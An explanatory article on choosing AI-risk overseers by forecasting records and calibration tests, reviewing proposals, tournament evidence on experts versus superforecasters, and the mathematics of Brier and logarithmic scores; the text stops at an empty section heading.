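# Judging AI Risk Overseers by Forecasting Records and Calibration Tests

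## What is proposed, and the terms it uses

People who oversee the risks of artificial intelligence are usually chosen for their past work, such as publishing research, holding public office, or running a large organization. A few proposals would also consider how well the probabilities a person gave for future events matched what happened. The methods come from forecasting research, in which investigators ask people for such probabilities and score them once the outcomes are known.

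A nominating committee might have one seat to fill on the board of a company that builds advanced AI. One candidate is a machine-learning researcher with prizes and much-cited papers. The other has no papers, but has spent six years assigning probabilities to public questions, many of them about AI, and has beaten most of the people who answered the same ones. The board will have to decide whether new models are safe enough to release, which partly depends on estimating how likely various harms are. Unlike the researcher's CV, the forecaster's score offers some direct evidence of skill at making such estimates, though perhaps on the wrong questions.

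Both candidates want to become overseers, meaning people with a formal duty to judge AI risk and act on it. Company directors and regulatory officials are overseers, and trustees can be too. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints directors, and Anthropic reports that the Trust's appointees now make up a majority of the board. Members of official expert panels are also overseers. The European Union has recruited 60 experts to a scientific panel whose duties, according to the European Commission, include alerting its AI Office to systemic risks. A columnist with strong views on AI is not an overseer because they have no such duty, although the same scoring methods would work on them.

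Two recent appointments show how AI companies use credentials as evidence of good judgment. In September 2026 OpenAI added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee that governs its safety practices. He had led research there on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) quotes the company's chair praising the rigour of that work. When Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic cited his eight years leading the US Federal Reserve and his Nobel Prize. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said his judgment would make the company "better at anticipating and responding to" AI's effects on work and economies, a claim about foresight that the company supported by citing his career.

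Advice to companies follows the same pattern. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier recommend considering candidates' expertise, diversity, seniority and public perception. They value seniority partly because senior people tend to know more and partly because management may take them more seriously. They define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but none of their four criteria tests whether a candidate can judge probabilities.

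Credentials have some value. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers chose to survey 272 AI risk specialists rather than forecasters with proven records, because they judged that generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical kinds of risk apart. They accepted that the specialists' probabilities may match reality less well, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists whether to use top forecasters instead of domain experts, or alongside them, as an unsolved question.

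### The vocabulary of a forecasting record

A *probability forecast* is a stated chance, from 0% to 100%, that a precisely defined event will happen by a set date. For example, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have given a 15% chance that the chief executive of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet will publicly commit to specific limits on the autonomy of the company's AI systems before 1 January 2027. "AI firms will have to rein in their systems eventually" is not a probability forecast, because it gives no probability or date and doesn't define what would count as reining in.

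A question *resolves* when its outcome is known and someone can score the forecasts. One Metaculus question asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce, before 2026, a safety pause on all training runs above a certain size, so its outcome was known by the end of 2025. Vague wording can make a question harder to resolve. If a question asks whether a "leading AI lab" will have "no internal safety team", someone has to decide which labs count as leading and what counts as a safety team.

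A *track record* is a person's scored forecasts on questions that have resolved. If a forecaster has answered 150 questions and 90 have resolved, the track record is the forecasts on those 90. The other 60 don't count yet, and they may well include every question about catastrophe.

*Calibration* is the match between stated chances and frequencies. Say the candidate answered "70%" on 20 of the resolved questions. If 14 of those events happened, the candidate was well calibrated at that level. If only nine did, the candidate was overconfident, since events given a 70% chance came about 45% of the time. (Twenty is a small number, and luck alone will often shift the count by two.)

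In a *forecasting tournament*, many people forecast the same questions and the organisers rank the forecasters by score. Sharing the questions makes the ranking useful because nobody can look more accurate than the others by choosing to forecast only near-certainties.

A *superforecaster* is someone selected for top tournament scores, originally about the best 2% of forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a research team that took part in a US intelligence agency's tournament from 2011. Superforecasters can have any occupation. The politics website Good Authority gives the example of Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska. Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray* profiles an AI risk management expert who is also a chapter lead for the International AI Safety Report, so the committee's two candidates can occasionally be the same person. Interest in people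 like Flack grew out of the finding that some non-experts match or beat experts at prediction. The Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) reviews that finding.

### Scoring people in public

Good Authority complains that the public knows more about Flack's accuracy than about that of famous newspaper columnists whom decision-makers read. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-led the Good Judgment Project, told the New Statesman that tournaments make it easier for politicians to assess the predictive records of the experts who advise them. But tournaments cover only those who enter, so some proposals would score people on what they have already said in public, with or without their consent.

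The most developed proposal is "reliability tracking", one of five tools in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of ideas for using AI to help people work out whom to trust. Software would compile a database of someone's public statements, then sample and date claims and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would check facts against primary sources, predictions against later events, and promises against what the person did. Each type of claim would get a separate rating, which readers could open to see the method. The tool might also identify patterns, such as a chief executive who is reliable on one topic but habitually overpromises on another. The browser would display a warning about people with poor ratings.

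Forethought gives a reason specific to technology governance, which is that many people who describe a technology's future stand to gain if a particular outcome seems likely. Rewarding good records would shift attention away from whoever is most persuasive. The cost looks manageable, with Forethought estimating cents to hundreds of dollars per person for a record of hundreds to tens of thousands of claims. It notes that early prototypes exist, and expects more difficulty in getting people to care, winning their trust and avoiding lawsuits.

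Vague statements are the method's obvious technical weakness, and Forethought's best guess is to average over the plausible readings. Suppose an executive says that AI agents will "soon do most office work". If the software gives 60% weight to a reading that came true and 40% to one that did not, the claim scores 0.6. The executive's rating then depends partly on how a language model interpreted an ambiguous sentence. People also seldom give percentages in interviews, so a record built this way would show a nominating committee roughly how often a candidate was right, but very little about the candidate's calibration.

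A version for AI alone, in circulation since March 2026, would be a public website for looking up the full prediction history of anyone people might defer to on the subject, including laboratory staff, well-known academics and superforecasters. It would collect forecasts from existing platforms and add predictions from podcasts, posts and interviews, which any user could submit and moderators would check. If a prediction was too vague for a numerical score, the site could assign it a precise meaning or give it an impressionistic grade marked as uncertain. The motive is that people currently benefit from being vague, because precise predictions can turn out visibly wrong. One worry is that readers would start copying the highest-rated people, who would be copying each other, and that reliance on a few reputations would replace a lot of independent thought.

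A committee could consult either tool, as it might consult a reference, but neither would appoint or remove anybody. Forethought suggests a version for use inside organisations to help managers learn whose predictions are worth listening to, which is about as close as the proposal comes to personnel decisions.

### Validating forecasts before they trigger regulation

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck objects that many existing proposals wait until a model has shown a dangerous capability, which may be too late. He proposes that regulators act on forecasts instead, and that the forecasters, which are mostly AI systems, first show that they are reliable.

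An outside or government agency would build several of these "evaluators" from different underlying models and keep their identity secret from the companies. Each would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. They would run in an environment with no outgoing network connection, and their only outputs would be probabilities and a confidential explanation for the regulator.

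Each evaluator would then produce *conditional forecasts*, which are probabilities for one event given another event or action. Abaluck wants them to be as exact as a betting contract. In his example, the condition is that OpenAI deploys a model called GPT-7 with general access before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The event is that an AI-assisted biological incident anywhere in the world kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029, and that access to the model is a substantial contributing cause. Other forecasts would look one, three, six and twelve months ahead.

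Nobody can check an evaluator's accuracy on disasters like that one, so Abaluck would test it on things that happen more often: model release dates, the benchmark results of unreleased models, and security incidents short of disaster. He asks whether evaluators with inside information can beat public forecasts of these, whether they can predict the precursors of catastrophe, and whether they do better than superforecasters or prediction markets at both tasks. Until evaluators match them, superforecasters would supply additional forecasts at longer intervals. By his analysis, the best models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than proven superforecasters, though start-up founders in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* claim to be beating the markets already.

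Once validated, the forecasts would work as a tripwire. A rule fixed in advance would combine the separate risks into one headline figure. If that figure were high enough, frontier development would halt while people carried out an audit. Work could restart once the forecast probability of disaster if work restarted had fallen and stayed down for a set period. Abaluck says a more than 10% risk of extinction within a year would demand immediate action, but leaves the actual threshold to later work.

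The rule for combining risk estimates deserves more attention than Abaluck gives it, because it can determine whether development pauses. Suppose the evaluators report a 2% risk of a biological disaster, 4% for loss of control over an AI system and 1% for a cyberattack of similar gravity, and the tripwire is 5%. Abaluck mentions taking the maximum, which is 4%, so development would continue. But if the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one occurring is 1 − (0.98 × 0.96 × 0.99), or about 6.9%, which would stop development.

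*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) provides a small precedent for testing a panel's forecasts before relying on its judgment. The researchers wanted a panel of language models to estimate how much confidence a safety case deserves. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They first ran the panel on 100 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The comparison with human forecasters was uneven, because more than six months could separate the two sets of answers and it was unclear what information the models should get.

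Abaluck's scheme tests a forecasting instrument but not the people who read the dashboard and order the pause. The same logic could easily apply to them, by checking how well someone does on questions that are answered early before trusting them on questions that aren't.

### Making a score a condition of appointment

Nobody appears to have proposed in print that AI directors, trustees or regulators should need a forecasting score to take office. The published selection criteria for the main expert panels do not require one either.

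The largest example is the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly (2025) asked for 40 members chosen for outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective and balanced representation, with full disclosure of conflicts of interest. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required a form and a CV of up to three pages. It listed "foresight and scenario-building" among many relevant fields but did not require a record of having done it well. The United Nations reports that more than 2,600 people applied, so about one in 65 got a seat. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), an earlier design for the panel, concentrated on technical expertise and on keeping out people with ties to industry or government.

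The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) comes a little nearer to the proposal. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, proven scientific impact and independence from AI providers. "Forecasting of AI capabilities and risks" was one of the specialisms that could qualify them, and the criteria included an ability to work "diligently, accurately and objectively". But the Commission asked for a CV, a statement of motivation and a declaration of interests, none of which measures accuracy, so a person could join as a forecasting specialist without ever having had a forecast scored.

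Anthropic says its trustees are chosen for expertise and are independent of management and investors. Neither its announcement about Bernanke nor Axios' report on Christiano mentions a forecasting record. A rule that overseers be judged by forecasting records or calibration tests could still exist in a company's bylaws or an American state law.

The closest thing to an appointment test is a proposal from electoral politics. A column in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, written with the 2020 US election in view, proposed that would-be presidents spend four years publicly forecasting dozens of world events. The columnist would vote based on how accurate each candidate was and how much they improved. Candidates could hire brilliant forecasters to help, which the columnist would allow because assembling a good team is part of the job. A nominating committee might be less willing to allow such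 help when it is trying to assess a single director's own judgement.

### Three doubts

All of these schemes need outcomes to produce a score, but the events that matter most to an overseer are rare, distant or both. The standard example is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that no forecast of its arrival has resolved, so nobody has a track record on it. A forecaster who is well calibrated about next year's benchmark results may still be badly wrong about the next two decades.

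People can also game their forecasting records. Forethought expects them to delete predictions that turned out wrong, or to make only safe and boring ones, and would respond by also tracking who deletes statements and who says anything interesting. A patient person could build a good record on unimportant questions, then use that credibility to mislead people with one forecast on an important question. Overseers, unlike columnists, can also influence the events they forecast. For example, a director who has forecast a 90% chance that the company will delay its next model can vote on whether to delay it.

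The last doubt is whether forecasting skill carries over to decisions. Abaluck concedes that his conditional forecasts can indicate that some action is needed, but "do not reveal the right action". To choose the right action, a regulator would need to know how each possible response changes the risk. Two well-calibrated directors might both put the chance of a serious accident at 3%, yet one might vote to release the model and the other to hold it back.

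## What forecasting tournaments found about credentials and skill

Most of the evidence for preferring scores to credentials comes from political forecasting. In the oldest large study, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to give probabilities for events up to five years away. In 1988, the questions included whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) write in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, or even chance. A simple rule might predict that nothing will change, or that an event will happen as often as it has in the past.

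*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports that the experts beat undergraduates, but that the better statistical models were far more accurate than even the best experts. The best experts' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, where giving every event the same probability would explain none of it and perfect foresight would explain all of it. Experience had no effect on accuracy. The experts most in demand with the media tended to forecast worse than the rest.

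Attachment to a doctrine also hurt forecasters' judgment. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's terms, calling forecasters hedgehogs if they explained as much as they could with a single theory and foxes if they combined several. He found the foxes less prone to overconfidence.

Tetlock's book is evidence that a precisely relevant specialism adds little to political forecasts, though people often remember it as proof that amateurs forecast as well as experts. Leech and Yagudin (2022) checked the book for *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a short review for the research consultancy Arb. They found that Tetlock's main experiment compared specialists with PhDs against people with PhDs in other specialisms. He called the second group "dilettantes", a word he defined only in the last appendix. Both groups far outperformed the undergraduates, so the book is poor evidence against expertise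 in general.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 a report from the US National Academy of Sciences urged intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, responded with a tournament in which five research groups competed to produce the best probabilities for the same world events. Mellers and Tetlock led one of the five, the Good Judgment Project. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) say in *Superforecasting* that the whole initiative recruited more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions by 2015.

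The published experiments are smaller. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament, which began with 2,246 participants and covered 199 questions. The project recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Participants needed at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, so these "amateurs" were well educated. They received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, however well they forecast.

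The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without training. The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. At the end of the first year, the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, became the first superforecasters, and the researchers put them in five elite teams of 12.

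The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each forecast, this takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and squares it, and the final score is the average. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The project used a version that runs from 0 to 2. Halving its figures gives the 0-to-1 version, exactly for questions with two possible answers, which most were, and roughly for the others. The second-year scores then look like this, according to when people made their forecasts:

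| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone improved the score by about 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and the two together by 28%. Superforecasters halved the score, where lower is better. Their first-week forecasts were about as good as the last-week forecasts of untrained people working alone, who by then had far more news to go on. The Hindustan Times reports a related result, that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

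Random assignment makes the gains from training and teamwork fairly trustworthy. The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret because it combines the effect of selecting good people with the effect of putting them in good teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". A nominating committee that appoints one superforecaster to a board of seven gets the benefit of selection but not the benefit of a team of superforecasters.

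### Did the best forecasters stay the best?

High ranks tended to last from one year to the next, which suggests they were not mostly luck. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the usual figures from Tetlock's later book on the project. About 70% of one year's superforecasters kept their status the next year, and the correlation between people's accuracy in successive years was 0.65. With pure luck, about 2% would have kept their status.

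Nearly a third of the elite forecasters lost their place, but Mellers and her co-authors saw no sign that the group as a whole slipped back towards the average in its second year. The elite teams may have helped members keep their rank. If so, the 70% who kept it would be an overestimate for people working on their own.

A 2015 analysis by Mellers and colleagues provides a cleaner test because it leaves out the elite teams. It followed 743 people who had taken part in both years and made at least 30 predictions each, more than 150,000 forecasts in total. Once the first 25 questions had closed, of which people had answered about 15 on average, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. On the remaining questions, over almost two years, the early leaders stayed ahead by more than half a standard deviation on average. People who did well on one region or type of question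 also tended to do well on others.

Fifteen answers were enough to separate two groups of 100, which is strong evidence for selecting people by track record. Ranking two individual candidates takes more questions.

The same analysis tested other possible signs of a good forecaster. Scores on a political knowledge test and on intelligence tests both had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy, each accounting for about 5% of the differences in accuracy between people. The correlation was 0.30 for being in a team, 0.17 for being trained and 0.10 for open-minded thinking. People's ratings of themselves as hedgehogs or foxes had no significant correlation with accuracy. This result relies on one question about how people see themselves, so it doesn't refute Tetlock, but it suggests that a committee can't find foxes by asking candidates whether they are foxes.

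The knowledge test is the closest measure here to a credential, and the 0.22 figure probably understates how well knowledge predicts forecasting skill. Everyone in the sample was already well informed by ordinary standards, and differences within a select group usually predict less than differences across the population. But the same would apply to a shortlist of directors, since they would all have impressive CVs.

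### Standing and accuracy among scientists

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested credentials more directly. The researchers ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as public health, biosecurity and frog ecology. The groups ranged from newcomers to people with 50 years of experience and more than 200 publications. After introductions that often lasted about a minute each, participants privately rated how well everyone in the room, including themselves, would answer questions about the group's subject. They then estimated five to ten quantities that the researchers could check, discussed their answers, and estimated again.

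The experts' ratings of themselves closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.94, and the ratings generally went up with years of experience. But an expert's standing was a weak guide to their accuracy. None of the 12 correlations between standing and accuracy (one for each of two rounds of answers in six workshops) was statistically significant. Burgman and his co-authors concluded that each group contained some consistently accurate people, and that the only way to find them was to test everybody.

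I would be a mistake to read this as showing that standing is worthless.

In the second round, five of the six correlations favoured the better-regarded experts, and their simple average was about 0.21, close to the figure for political knowledge in the Good Judgment Project. With only 13 to 25 people in a group, a modest real effect would usually fail to reach significance. In the fifth workshop the correlation was 0.44, which is just short of the usual threshold for 20 people. The results are consistent with standing helping a little, but much less than the experts assumed.

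Discussion helped more. Average accuracy improved in all six workshops once people had compared answers, and the group's average afterwards was generally as good as the estimate of its best-regarded member, or better. (In the fifth workshop the best-regarded person came second and slightly beat the average.)

A later study from the same tradition, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, had similar results with 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Professors and doctors did no better than people without those titles, and neither age nor type of employer made a clear difference. The 54 people who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't. This is some evidence in favour of credentials, but the researchers compared people on several characteristics, so one difference could easily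 be chance.

The questions in the reef study were about future events, but those in Burgman's workshops were about facts that somebody already knew or could look up. An expert might be good at estimating the spread of a weed and bad at predicting what a government will do about it, or the reverse.

### Analysts who forecast well

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes collected 1,514 forecasts from the internal reports of 15 government intelligence analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts were subject experts, usually with postgraduate degrees, and their reports gave numerical probabilities. One forecast, for instance, gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

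The analysts' Brier score was 0.074. They would have scored 0.240 by giving every event the same probability, equal to the overall frequency. Of their forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 20% for Tetlock's best experts. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

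The main fault in the forecasts Mandel and Barnes studied was underconfidence. When the researchers made the forecasts more extreme after the fact, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%, the typical gap between stated chances and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

The analysts' scores are not directly comparable with those of Tetlock's experts because the two groups answered different questions. The analysts forecast what their own reports called for, usually less than a year ahead, and managers and colleagues reviewed the numbers, so the scores partly reflect the work of the office. Mandel and Barnes also left out forecasts that were too vague to score. Including those with unclear outcomes, with partial credit, raised the Brier score to 0.090, and treating words like "could" as 50% raised it to 0.097, both still good scores. In a 2017 follow-up, *Geopolitical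 Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes scored another 2,013 forecasts. They again found good calibration with underconfidence, and found no support for the idea that the questions were simply easy.

Mandel and Barnes suspect that accountability explains some of the difference. Tetlock's experts knew that he would analyse their answers anonymously, whereas the analysts had to defend theirs to sceptical managers and officials. If they are right, the conditions in which people forecast may matter about as much as who they are. This is hard to check in the United States, where the intelligence community does not systematically score its estimates, as Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*.

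### The 30% claim

The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they beat intelligence analysts who had classified information by about 30%. The study that people usually cite for this, by IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues, measured something else. David Ignatius of the Washington Post reported something close to the claim in November 2013, citing a participant in the project, and Slate Star Codex later repeated it as a victory over "professional CIA analysts".

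Goldstein's team used 139 questions from 2013 and 2014 to compare a prediction market for intelligence analysts with the Good Judgment Project's best method for pooling forecasts from thousands of regular forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. The market's trading prices served as probabilities. The pooling method gave more weight to people with good records, among other things, and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. It was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market.

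The study compared two systems that differed in more than their members. Leech and Yagudin argue that the pooling method produced part of the lead, because the project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts when both groups used prediction markets. The forecasters' simple average did notably worse than the analysts' market. A critic replied under the review that the gap could have other causes, such as the payments to the project's forecasters or the analysts' excessive trust in secret information. Nobody has separated these effects.

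Good Judgment is the company that grew out of the project. Two of its executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, have since conceded that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. Their best substitute is an indirect comparison, in which a market of only superforecasters did about as well as the pooling method that had beaten the analysts a year earlier.

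The analysts may not have been forecasting as experts. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is* (2019) notes that they were a small, self-selected group who may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues. In a comment on Leech and Yagudin's review, Christian Ruhl adds that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble.

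| Comparison | Like for like? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project's pooled forecasts and the analysts' market | Same questions, different methods | Project 34.7% more accurate |
| Project forecasters' market and the analysts' market | Same questions and similar method | About equal |
| Individual superforecasters and individual analysts | No data | Unknown |
| Canadian analysts and Tetlock's experts | Different questions and conditions | Analysts much more accurate |

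Leech and Yagudin found only one study, which was unpublished, that compared a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts. The forecasters won by about 3%. Leech and Yagudin are 99% confident that good forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but think there is little evidence that they beat experts. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the research they reviewed didn't include superforecasters, and said that the best results come from combining forecasters and experts.

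The evidence that some people consistently forecast better than others matters more for choosing an overseer than whether superforecasters beat experts. Ruhl similarly says that forecasting platforms are more promising for identifying real experts than for beating them. A committee could use forecasting scores to choose between two machine-learning researchers without assuming that a skilled forecaster from outside the field would do better than both.

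### What the tournaments leave out

IARPA chose the questions for its tournament, and they reflect what intelligence agencies want to know. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, lists questions about Taiwan's presidential election, Greece's credit rating, the price of oil and an outbreak of bird flu in China. Another question was about seven Italian experts convicted of manslaughter for failing to give adequate warning of the L'Aquila earthquake, and whether a court would reduce or overturn any of their sentences by April 2013. The experts had faced a much harder question, about the chance of a disaster that might never come, and AI overseers have to answer questions of that kind.

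The questions also resolved quickly. They stayed open for 102 days on average in the first two years, and almost all closed within about a year. More recent contests also have short horizons. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, but as the Hindustan Times notes, the contest's four-month horizon doesn't test forecasts over years. Tetlock's first study did cover forecasts five years ahead, with discouraging results. The later Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about catastrophes as far off as 2100, and most of those forecasts can't be scored yet.

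Specialist knowledge may also help more in forecasting AI than in forecasting politics. Leech and Yagudin give this a 40% chance of being true in complex fields like machine learning, and suggest recruiting competent researchers who are keen on forecasting instead of relying on generalists. Political forecasters can learn most of what they need from the news, but predicting what a larger model will be able to do requires understanding how such models improve.

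Tournament forecasters volunteered, chose which questions to answer, and had no responsibility for what happened next, whereas directors and regulators have to deal with whatever comes up. A committee can't learn from these studies how the sort of person it usually appoints would score, or whether such people would agree to a test, although only one of the 124 participants in Burgman's workshops refused to share their estimates.

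Overseers also forecast the results of work they are responsible for, and there is some evidence that credentialed people do this badly. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports on lead researchers' forecasts for their own trials. On average they gave a 72% chance that a trial would finish on time, and 13% did. Their Brier score on that question was 0.52, about twice as bad as saying 50% every time. They were moderately good at telling which trials would achieve their main scientific result, but they expected too much of their own projects. A director who forecasts whether the company's next model will be safe by its launch date is in much the same position.

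## Scoring forecasts and telling skill from luck

Most of the tournament results are based on the Brier score, which was developed to score weather forecasts. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that scoring schemes tempted forecasters to hedge or game the system, and so predict something other than what they expected. A nominating committee that scores its candidates has the same problem, because anyone who knows the scoring scheme can tailor their answers to it.

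### Two scores that reward honesty

Take a candidate who believes that an event has a chance q of happening and reports a chance p. The Brier penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. By the candidate's own lights, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right depends only on the event. The second is zero when the candidate reports q and positive otherwise, so honest reporting gives the best expected score. A score with this property is *proper*. A candidate who believes 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90%, and 0.30 for saying 100%. Brier wrote that a forecaster would be "fooling nobody but himself" if he tried to beat the score by using only 0% and 100% without the skill to justify it.

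Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, a candidate who believed an event was 70% likely would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%. A committee that used this score would reward candidates for exaggerating their confidence.

The main alternative is the *logarithmic score*, in which the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who says 70% gets a penalty of 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / [p(1 − p)], which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected penalty is again lowest at p = q.

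The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near 0% and 100%. If an event happens, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.1% receive nearly equal Brier penalties of 0.980 and 0.998, but logarithmic penalties of 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who gave it 0% receives a Brier penalty of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, defends the infinite penalty by comparing that forecaster to a gambler who has bet everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play.

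MacKay also gives an example in which the Brier score looks unfair. Before a football match, one person gives the favourite a 50% chance of winning, a 30% chance of drawing and a 20% chance of losing. Another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. The favourite wins, and the first person gets a slightly better Brier score despite giving the actual result a lower probability, because the score also depends on how each person divided the remaining probability between the other two results. The logarithmic score ignores the probabilities given to results that didn't happen. This problem can't arise when there are only two possible answers, which is a good reason for a committee to stick to yes-or-no questions.

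A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts when forecasters try to maximize their expected score. MacKay points out that it can stop rewarding honesty when there is a prize for coming first. A board seat is such a prize, so candidates could still deliberately exploit the scoring rule.

### Calibration, discrimination and difficulty

An average score doesn't tell a committee what a candidate is good at, but it can be taken apart. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that all the 80% forecasts are together, and let f be the share of all the events that happened. Then

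Brier score = difficulty − discrimination + miscalibration

*Difficulty* is f(1 − f), the score from giving every event the probability f. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the events happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher chances to events that happen than to events that don't. It is measured by the average squared distance between f and how often the events in each group happened. *Miscalibration* is the average squared distance between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Statisticians usually call the three parts uncertainty, resolution and reliability, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits the split to a 1973 paper by Murphy. The logarithmic score has a similar split, as does every strictly proper score, according to Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008).

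Here are four imaginary candidates who forecast events, half of which happen. The last three are on the right side of 50% four times in five and differ only in how confident their forecasts are.

| Candidate says | Difficulty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
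| 95% or 5% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.1825 | 0.64 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

The first candidate is perfectly calibrated but useless as a forecaster. A committee that looked only at calibration could not distinguish this candidate from the second, who is equally well calibrated but knows much more.

The third candidate is badly overconfident but still scores much better than the first. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns about such cases, because a decision that weighs a probability against consequences needs the probability to be right. If a board holds back a model whenever the chance of a serious incident exceeds 10%, a director who says 5% will vote to release it, yet events to which the third candidate gives 5% happen 20% of the time.

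The ranking of the last two candidates also depends on the score. The overconfident one does better on the Brier score, and the timid one does better on the logarithmic score. Both scores are proper, so the committee has to decide how heavily to penalize overconfidence, preferably before it sees any names.

Miscalibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination, which no arithmetic can fix. If a committee knows that events a candidate calls 95% likely happen 80% of the time, it can adjust the candidate's forecasts, much as Mandel and Barnes made the Canadian analysts' forecasts more extreme after the fact. Calibration still matters for this job because directors vote on their own numbers, with no statistician to correct them first. The errors can be large. In a series of 85 rain forecasts in Brier's data, it rained only half the time when the forecasters had put the chance at 80% or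 more.

All of these parts have to be estimated from the record, and small records exaggerate miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated candidate who makes 100 forecasts, ten each at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, will on average show a miscalibration of about 0.017 through luck alone. That is close to the overconfident candidate's 0.0225 in the table. An uneven calibration chart based on 100 forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a candidate is poorly calibrated.

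### Why raw scores on different questions don't compare

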